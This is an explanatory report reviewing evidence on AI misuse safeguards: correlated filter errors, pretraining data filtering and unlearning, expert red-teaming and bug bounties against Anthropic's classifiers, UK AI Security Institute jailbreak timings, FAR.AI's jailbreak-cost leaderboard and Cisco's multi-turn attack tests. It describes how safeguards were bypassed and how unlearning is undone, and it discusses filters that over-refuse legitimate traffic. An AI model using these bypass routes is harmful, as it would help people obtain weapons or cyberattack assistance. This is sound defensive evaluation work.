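
A second filter can catch attacks that the first one missed, but shared mistakes limit the gain, as they do when a second check screens out false alarms. Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of harmful prompts. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that the pair misses 1%. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

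Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful prompts will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent. If the second filter misses half of the prompts that the first missed, the pair misses 5%.

Filters' errors are rarely independent because some prompts are hard for every filter. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts are easy and each of two filters misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter then misses 10% of harmful prompts overall. If the two filters' errors are independent within each group, 0.04% of the easy prompts and 67% of the hard ones get past both filters. That is 6.8% of all harmful prompts, nearly seven times the 1% we would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

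The general rule for two filters whose errors are unrelated on prompts of equal difficulty is

P(both miss) = m_A × m_B + C,

where m_A and m_B are the filters' average miss rates. C is the covariance of their miss rates across prompts, which is positive when the two filters struggle with the same prompts and negative when they struggle with different ones.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a decades-old experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A later study that the paper cites found the same problem in language models. A majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability by less than half as much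 as it would have if the models' errors were independent.

A second filter bought from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most of the cases where both were wrong.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested whether safeguards against jailbreaks fail on the same harmful requests. The highest correlation, 0.646 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, was between two probes that read the same model's internal signals at different depths. Two filters with that correlation that each miss 10% of harmful requests would both miss 6.8% of them, the same as in the invented example. But the paper attacked each safeguard separately. In a real pipeline, a single prompt has to beat both, which may be harder.

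A company that combines filters with opposite weaknesses can miss fewer harmful requests than it would if the filters' misses were independent. In tests by Xin and colleagues, GradSafe caught 97% of undisguised harmful requests but none of the prompts from the function-based attack. InjecGuard caught only 47% of the undisguised requests but, on six of the seven models, every function-based prompt. (Its figures for the seventh contradict each other.) If half of the harmful traffic were of each kind, GradSafe would miss about 52% and InjecGuard about 27%. Together they would probably miss less than 1%, compared with 14% if their misses were independent.

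A service that blocks whatever either filter flags also gets false positives from both. GradSafe flagged 12% of the harmless requests and InjecGuard flagged 6%, so together they would flag between 12% and 18%.

These calculations treat a miss rate as a fixed property of a filter. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that both filters miss. The jump from 28.4% to 88.3% in the follow-up by Xin and colleagues suggests that a rate measured on a fixed list may mean little against such an attacker. Extra filters also do little against the user Glukhov and colleagues describe, who spreads a project over separate conversations.

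### Taking the material out before training

Removing hazardous training data might still protect a model after its weights are public. *Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of this.

The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They compiled a blocklist of terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. This two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

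Measuring what the filtered models still knew was difficult. On the standard four-option multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, while the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model couldn't compare the options. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

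The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training models on deliberately false biology did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could now run the ten thousand training steps needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100. *Deep Ignorance* had conceded that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, but predicted that the data would be the main obstacle. The fairly harmless documents and test questions it used had cost their makers over $200,000,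 and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) directly challenged this result. It reported that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can vanish or even reverse in a short retraining test, which was repeated three times. The filtered model's resistance to retraining may therefore depend on conditions that the original experiment did not vary, but the finding doesn't show that the model had already learned the material.

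Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences rather than in text. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of their mutations, while its results on other proteins hardly changed. But the removed sequences are publicly available, and further training on them restored the lost performance at a cost of between $47 and $79.

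Filtering training data can keep knowledge out of a model, but how long it stays out depends heavily on how easy the missing material is to find. Filtering offers more protection when few people have written the knowledge down than when it consists of sequences in a public database.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, to try to keep more of the harmless text. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. For the same loss of medical ability, deleting tokens harmed biology less than deleting documents did. Token filtering left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, near chance on two medical exams. It made the model slightly worse in biology and caused no noticeable loss in other subjects.

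The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For the document-filtered model, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in larger ones.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering helped a model learn to refuse requests about the filtered material, despite the worry that a model won't learn to refuse requests for dangerous material it has never seen. After refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more ordinary requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

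The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency to produce abuse or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on such facts. Fraud is similarly hard to filter out, because a developer can't remove the ability to write a persuasive email without removing much of what customers pay for.

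### Unlearning after training

A developer with a finished model can try unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge. This is much cheaper than starting again with cleaner data. Unlearning appears very effective at first, but retraining the model can bring the knowledge back.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares unlearning with several kinds of filtering, again using medicine as the stand-in and biology as its neighbour. The paper's own method, also called DETER, filters out medical documents and, at regular intervals during the original training, trains the model to predict some of them less well. The table gives the results for the largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts the right answer, so the aim is high loss on medicine and low loss on biology.

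| Method | Rise in medical loss | Rise in biology loss | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

Before any retraining, the model with unlearning looks the safest of the four, but undoing its safeguards takes only 1.5 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone. Undoing DETER takes 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering, and DETER harms biology performance less than unlearning does. Rathi and Radford found the same weakness in unlearning without any filtering. At their largest model size, undoing unlearning took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing their strongest token filter, even though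 the unlearned model initially made much worse medical predictions.

All four amounts of text are small. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a book, and two million tokens of books would fit on a shelf. The amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* test, partly because the two tests used different criteria. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens only until a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, which it might achieve partly by picking up the articles' style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about the removed subject. On medical questions, the DETER model remained worse than the filtered one even after longer retraining.

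People can also undo unlearning by accident. *Deep Ignorance* tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid it, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the harmful knowledge. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without knowing it was there.

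Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the researchers supplied the missing facts with each question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the passage containing each answer. The filtered models answered well, because filtering removes facts but not the ability to read them in a passage. Models with circuit breaking, with or without filtering, resisted this attack. None of the models resisted when the researchers combined retraining with supplied passages, which anyone who has the weights can do.

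The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits the harm from this failure. A model may still help by explaining or combining what it reads, so the danger is greatest when the facts are public but hard to use.

A company that hosts its own model could make use of the same weakness by training the model without the hazardous material and connecting it to a database of that material only for vetted scientists. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative method that confines the hazardous knowledge during training to a set of parameters that the developer can later delete. In experiments on Wikipedia text, this method removed more biology knowledge than data filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, and it coped better with mislabelled articles. Maiwald and colleagues note that a developer could keep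 the complete model for trusted users and give everyone else the version with those parameters removed.

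## Expert red-teaming of the strongest safeguards

Most laboratory tests send a filter a fixed list of prompts. In expert red-teaming, skilled people spend days or weeks on one system, often with the developer's cooperation, and change their approach whenever an attack fails. They usually get past the safeguards eventually, so the informative results are how much effort they needed and how much of the forbidden material they obtained.

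### Anthropic's filters and the first bounty

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English for what the filters should allow and block. For example, the rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions on the topics in the list, then harmless and harmful answers to them. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents new attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on all this and on ordinary harmless requests from contractors, which teach them what not to flag. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

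*Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first large test, a bounty programme on HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten. It explained the system's design to the testers and, for most of the programme, told them which of their answers had scored high enough and let them try once more. The paper estimates that they worked 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but cautions that this may be too high because it relies partly on hours the testers reported themselves.

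The testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five questions.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points by mentioning many things. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a fault in how Anthropic had connected the filter to the model, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. The paper doesn't count this fault against the classifiers, though it would count against the full pipeline, since an attacker can exploit a fault in any part of it.

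A bigger reservation is that this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, and a filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic should be hard to bypass.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing and refused much less, but the paper reports only automated attacks on it. According to Anthropic, 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts worked on Claude without the filters and 4.4% worked with them. The filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%, but they covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the rules from the bounty programme, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point figure therefore understates the refusals customers would have faced with the broader protection.

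In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past a version of the filters. It reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another participant's jailbreak a borderline case, because that participant had to feed in parts of the last answer.

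Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. Both points are fair, but a commercial service is open to more people for much longer. If a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours of combined effort to find, a hundred people working an hour a day would find one in just over five weeks. One success is weak evidence for a rate, but it suggests that such filters need regular repair.

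### The successor

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated safety filter that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues compare filters of that generation with three newer designs. They call an attack a high-risk flaw if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

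| Filters | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Flaws that answered all eight questions | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

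Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to every question, and they took an average of 27 hours each. The one attack that did so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The counts are too small to rank the three newer designs. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 attempts where the two-stage system's rate would have produced 1.7, which is little evidence of improvement. There is better evidence that the new designs beat the old pair, since together they had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts and the old rate would have produced about 19. This comparison is still rough, because the tests used different models behind the filters and, for the two-stage system, different questions and bounties.

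The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version holds only if a universal jailbreak must get answers to all eight questions. The one high-risk flaw arguably meets Cunningham and colleagues' own looser definition, which requires answers to a majority of them.

According to a footnote, no bounty hunter found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is more worrying than any of these rates, because it suggests that when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, the result may reflect who entered more than how strong the filter is.

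OpenAI's recent figures, such as Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreak tests, don't measure how much time or effort a determined expert would need to get past the safeguards. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal signals, and used automated red-teaming to look for universal jailbreaks. For Astra, it says it worked more on the model's own refusals and on safeguards that consider several conversations together. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an outside evaluation, reports that automated searches found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000.

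### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models from several developers, so its results are easier to compare than the companies' own. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, found every tested model highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Those models are long out of date, but the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards the institute had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

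In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compares biological misuse tests of two systems released six months apart. His red team at the institute got through the first system's safeguards in about 10 minutes, using a jailbreak that was already public. The second system took over seven hours, and the team had to develop a new jailbreak.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and part of the difference comes from whether a public jailbreak still worked. But the team's methods improved during its two years of testing, which makes the increase more impressive. Davies expects this contest to continue and thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

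The protection is also narrow. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A company can thus truthfully report that experts spent hours getting past its biology filters, even if its safeguards against other harmful requests fail within minutes.

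The institute found only a weak relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to attacks, although some researchers had hoped that models would become harder to trick as they became more intelligent. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. The R-squared was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

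The data came from attacks on AI agents rather than long attacks on weapons filters, and Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of ability. He notes that more capable models tended to resist slightly better. But this weak tendency can't explain a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours, which he attributes to companies' investment in separate classifiers and extra training. The institute adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

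In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less reliable measure of a safeguard's strength, because a computer can send thousands of prompts unattended. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes Davies's team using automated prompting on an unnamed system, which refused at first but eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. Account suspensions might have stopped an ordinary customer much sooner.

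Also in 2026, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

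Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes that non-biological requests took on the model in Davies's talk, which suggests that companies have started to take safeguards against cyber misuse more seriously. But it is not evidence that the best defences have improved on the seven hours of 2025. Since then, the institute's red team has published mostly on misconduct by models and on the monitors that developers use to catch it.

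### From hours to an estimate of risk

Seven hours is a long time for somebody who wants one answer and very little for somebody planning months of work. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn a red team's hours into an estimate of harm. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how long offenders are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the offender spends time t on it. Experts have to estimate all four.

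The red team supplies E(r), the time it takes to get r harmful requests past the safeguards. Suppose an offender with an unrestricted model would make Q requests a day. They would need r/Q days for r requests, and with safeguards they need r/Q + E(r). Clymer and colleagues assume that the chance of success after those requests is the same in both cases:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q).

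In this model, then, safeguards only make the project longer, and they reduce harm because some people give up.

Suppose that ten people a year make a serious attempt and that anyone who finishes the project has a 5% chance of causing the harm. With an unrestricted model it takes 20 days, and 40% of them last that long. Safeguards add 30 days, and only 10% last for 50. Without any model the project takes 200 days, and 2% finish. The expected number of successes is 0.2 a year with the unrestricted model, 0.05 with the safeguarded one and 0.01 with none. The safeguarded model therefore adds 0.04 successes a year, compared with 0.19 for the unrestricted one. (All these numbers are invented.)

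If the safeguards added only seven hours, nearly everyone who would have finished without them would still finish. With a universal jailbreak, E(r) hardly grows with the number of questions an offender asks.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also depends on how well the red team represents real attackers. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the novices in the model, have at least the same resources, and are paid well for breaking the safeguards. The institute's experts easily meet the skill condition, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours. Anthropic's testers also received feedback on their answers, which an attacker wouldn't get.

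The bounty hunters who failed to break the two-stage system were evidently less skilled than the experts who broke it. A novice doesn't need to match those experts if they can buy or copy what the experts find. The novice's budget of up to $30,000 is more than the top prize of $25,000 that Anthropic offered, so someone with a universal jailbreak to sell might get a better price from a criminal with that budget than from Anthropic.

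The formula also treats each attempt as independent, which is no longer true once somebody publishes a jailbreak that everyone can use. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep red-teaming after release, search social media and black markets, and buy jailbreaks that a novice could afford. They also simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level because harmful projects are slow, so a developer that responds within a month would be in time.

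That margin comes from example settings, and the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try, though it probably would. A search of the internet would also miss a jailbreak that its finder keeps private.

Of the safety case's assumptions, the one that developers can repair their safeguards has the least evidence. Anthropic's public challenge deliberately left out the daily retraining that the safety case assumes. Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier 19 days after suspending it, within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow, though those days included dealings with the government. OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5 may have worked, but the institute couldn't confirm it.

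Even a repair within a day may come too late to prevent some misuse. The safety case relies on an expert judgement that novices gain nothing extra beyond three successful requests a day. This seems doubtful because someone with a working jailbreak could ask a hundred questions in an evening and save the answers. In biology, they would probably need more help later, when an experiment went wrong, and by then the jailbreak might no longer work. But a cyberattack can be over much sooner. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem, so their argument gives little reassurance about a six-hour jailbreak for cyber requests.

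## Outside comparisons of commercial models

Expert testers usually study one system at a time with their own questions, which makes it hard to compare different companies' safeguards. A fair comparison needs the same requests, attacks and judges for every model. Several organisations outside the AI companies attempted such comparisons in 2026. Their rankings partly agree, and most of the disagreements arise because the tests measured different things.

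### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the most detailed of these comparisons in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They sent every request through the companies' APIs.

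The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. It adapted them instead of copying them, because companies tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate in public. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others change how it looks or follow up on the model's first answer. The team drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team left out adaptive attacks.

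The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half are technical requests that state no harmful purpose, which outside specialists reviewed, and the other half state the harmful aim openly. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it unless it worked on at least four. If a combination also passed a second round of 24 requests, the team tested it on all 72 in the domain. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on more than three quarters of those 72, while Cunningham and colleagues require only a majority.

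| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 249 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates matter more than the totals, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the 448 are variations on the same ideas. Someone picking combinations at random would need an average of about 16 tries to find one that worked on Grok and about 56 to find one that worked on Gemini. The red-teamer's choices worked on Grok more than half the time, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to any model.

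The team also put each request to each model ten times in plain words, without a jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. No model answered any of the openly harmful requests.

### What zero successes in 1,000 tries can show

Finding nothing in 1,000 tries does not prove that there is nothing to find. If a share p of all the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them 1,000 times in a row would be

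(1 - p)^1000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 random combinations would have worked on Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. There are more than 100 million combinations, so a share that small could still mean 300,000 working jailbreaks, although most would presumably be near-copies of one another.

The difference between the models is not due to luck. If Claude had been as easy to break as Gemini, the chance of 1,000 failed attempts in a row would have been less than one in 10 million.

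The bound covers random search only. The 500 expert combinations are not a random sample of anything, so their zeros give no similar limit on what another expert might find. Adaptive attacks are a bigger gap. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5, a model for which the UK AI Security Institute's experts developed one in six hours. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says openly that this was deliberately not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

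The automatic judging is a further weakness. A language model scored every answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. When people checked 600 answers, the judge had wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the harmless cases but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a combination that worked every time would score about 67% on average and fail.

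The real effect is probably smaller, because a strong jailbreak tends to produce explicit answers that are easier to recognise. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, an earlier version, so the threshold could be reached. The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are still likely to be too low. The same error could in principle have hidden jailbreaks of Claude and GPT, but some evidence suggests it did not. The 600 answers included 200 chosen at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the team counted no successful jailbreak among them.

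### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's best-known results are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These averages imply total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower figure, $24, for Grok in the cyber domain.

The same division gives no price for Claude or GPT, since it would mean dividing by zero. Their figure of "more than $14,200" comes from a different calculation, so FAR.AI's headline gap of over a hundredfold compares two different measures. The second calculation imagines an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is

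c × n × (V / W) × d.

Here c is the price of one request to the model, n is the average number of requests spent on each combination, V is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass the test. The last term, d, raises the cost if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. If nothing works, W is zero and the cost is infinite, so Timm and colleagues replace W with ln 20, or about 3.0. This assumes three successes in 1,000 combinations, which is the 0.3% bound again.

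We can use this measure to compare all four models. An attacker who checks each combination on eight requests, and fully tests only the promising ones, would pay between $102 and $206 for a jailbreak of Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the quick check and runs 103 requests on every combination would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. For the second attacker, the floor of $14,200 is only 2.3 times the cost of jailbreaking Gemini in its most expensive domain.

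The $14,200 floor is odd because it appears wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including Grok's and Gemini's results for biology, even though the formula uses each model's own price per request. It is also the same for both attackers. When no combination passes the quick check, the first attacker sends eight requests per combination and the second sends 103, so by the formula their floors should differ by a factor of about 13. If $14,200 is right for the second attacker, the first one's floor would be about $1,100. It is safer to read the figure as a marker for "nothing found" than as the price of breaking Claude.

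The figure is a lower bound on the average, although the paper's wording suggests that it is a minimum for every attacker. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would still have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries.

The prices also cover only the text sent and received, not the cost of acquiring FAR.AI's toolkit or of any accounts the attacker might lose. At Grok's success rate, an attacker would have to try about 16 combinations to find one jailbreak. With the 40 requests that FAR.AI used for each combination in its first round, that comes to more than 600 forbidden requests, which a company that monitors its accounts ought to notice.

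When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, the dollar amounts changed a lot but the order of the models stayed the same, so the order is more reliable than the amounts.

### Defences that rivals already use

Together with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the tested attacks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard is not necessarily secure, but people can break one that fails it in ways that other companies already prevent. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including separate filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. It suggests that governments could require the standard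 when they buy AI services.

The claim most relevant to adoption is that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology."

Two companies sell models that withstood all 1,500 combinations, so a commercial product can withstand them. But FAR.AI did not add a defence to Grok or Gemini and repeat the test, and it could not see everything that protected the other two companies' models. The table shows the share of technical requests, sent without any jailbreak, that FAR.AI recorded each company's API blocking before the model began to answer. It also shows the first attacker's estimated cost in dollars wherever FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak.

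| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% ($102) | 3% ($307) | 3% | 100% |
| Biological | 81% | 97% | 81% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% ($136) | 0% ($393) | 20% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% ($164) | 0% ($316) | 6% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% ($206) | 0% ($581) | 81% | 100% |

All four companies block most biological requests at this stage, and biology is the only domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The judge's misses may partly explain the absence of universal jailbreaks. Gemini's API blocked none of the technical requests about cyberattacks or explosives. Lack of technology is a poor explanation for the gap between domains, because Google and xAI already run such a block for biology. The companies may have put biology first because they consider it the most dangerous,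 or they may fear annoying customers in other domains, such as security professionals.

Safeguards other than early blocking can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's API stopped almost no chemical requests, yet no combination broke the model in that domain, so the protection must come mostly from the model's own refusals or from checks on its answers. Grok's API blocked more than a third of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still the easiest domain in which to break the model.

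FAR.AI's test contains no harmless requests, so a company could get a perfect result by refusing every question about chemistry. Claude's 100% in every row may reflect very accurate filters, or filters that also refuse a good deal of legitimate work. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's cyber filters to block many harmless requests. Scale Labs, which runs a separate leaderboard, reports one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests, and FAR.AI's ranking would be more useful if it included both. There is some reason to think the stricter companies would not do badly on the second score. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which compares how models handle biology questions, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests.

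Strong safeguards also take time to build. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic first deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. A competitor can read about the methods at once but still has to build and tune them. Yet Google has plenty of engineers, and its safety policy contains all nine elements on METR's checklist, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Gemini still had 249 universal jailbreaks, so a complete policy is little indication of how well a model's filters hold.

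FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Its paper records no replies from them. The clearest fix it documents is in Grok 4.5, where the expert combinations that had produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 produced none. In each of the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Private reports do sometimes lead to repairs. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI and Google made fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro after earlier disclosures.

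FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had made its main repair. The model had returned to service with a new classifier about two weeks earlier. The leaderboard would probably not have caught the problem that led to the suspension, because FAR.AI counts only universal bypasses and, as F5's *adversarial tales* recounts, Anthropic described this one as narrow and not universal. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust, but that is the company's own assessment, not a result under FAR.AI's protocol.

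### Attacks spread over a conversation

Cisco, which makes networking equipment and sells AI security products, published a larger comparison in May. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made nearly 7,000 further attacks within 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's latest reply.

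The success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. The next table shows nine of the models. The single-prompt rates for the three Nova models are calculated from the differences Conley and Chang report.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
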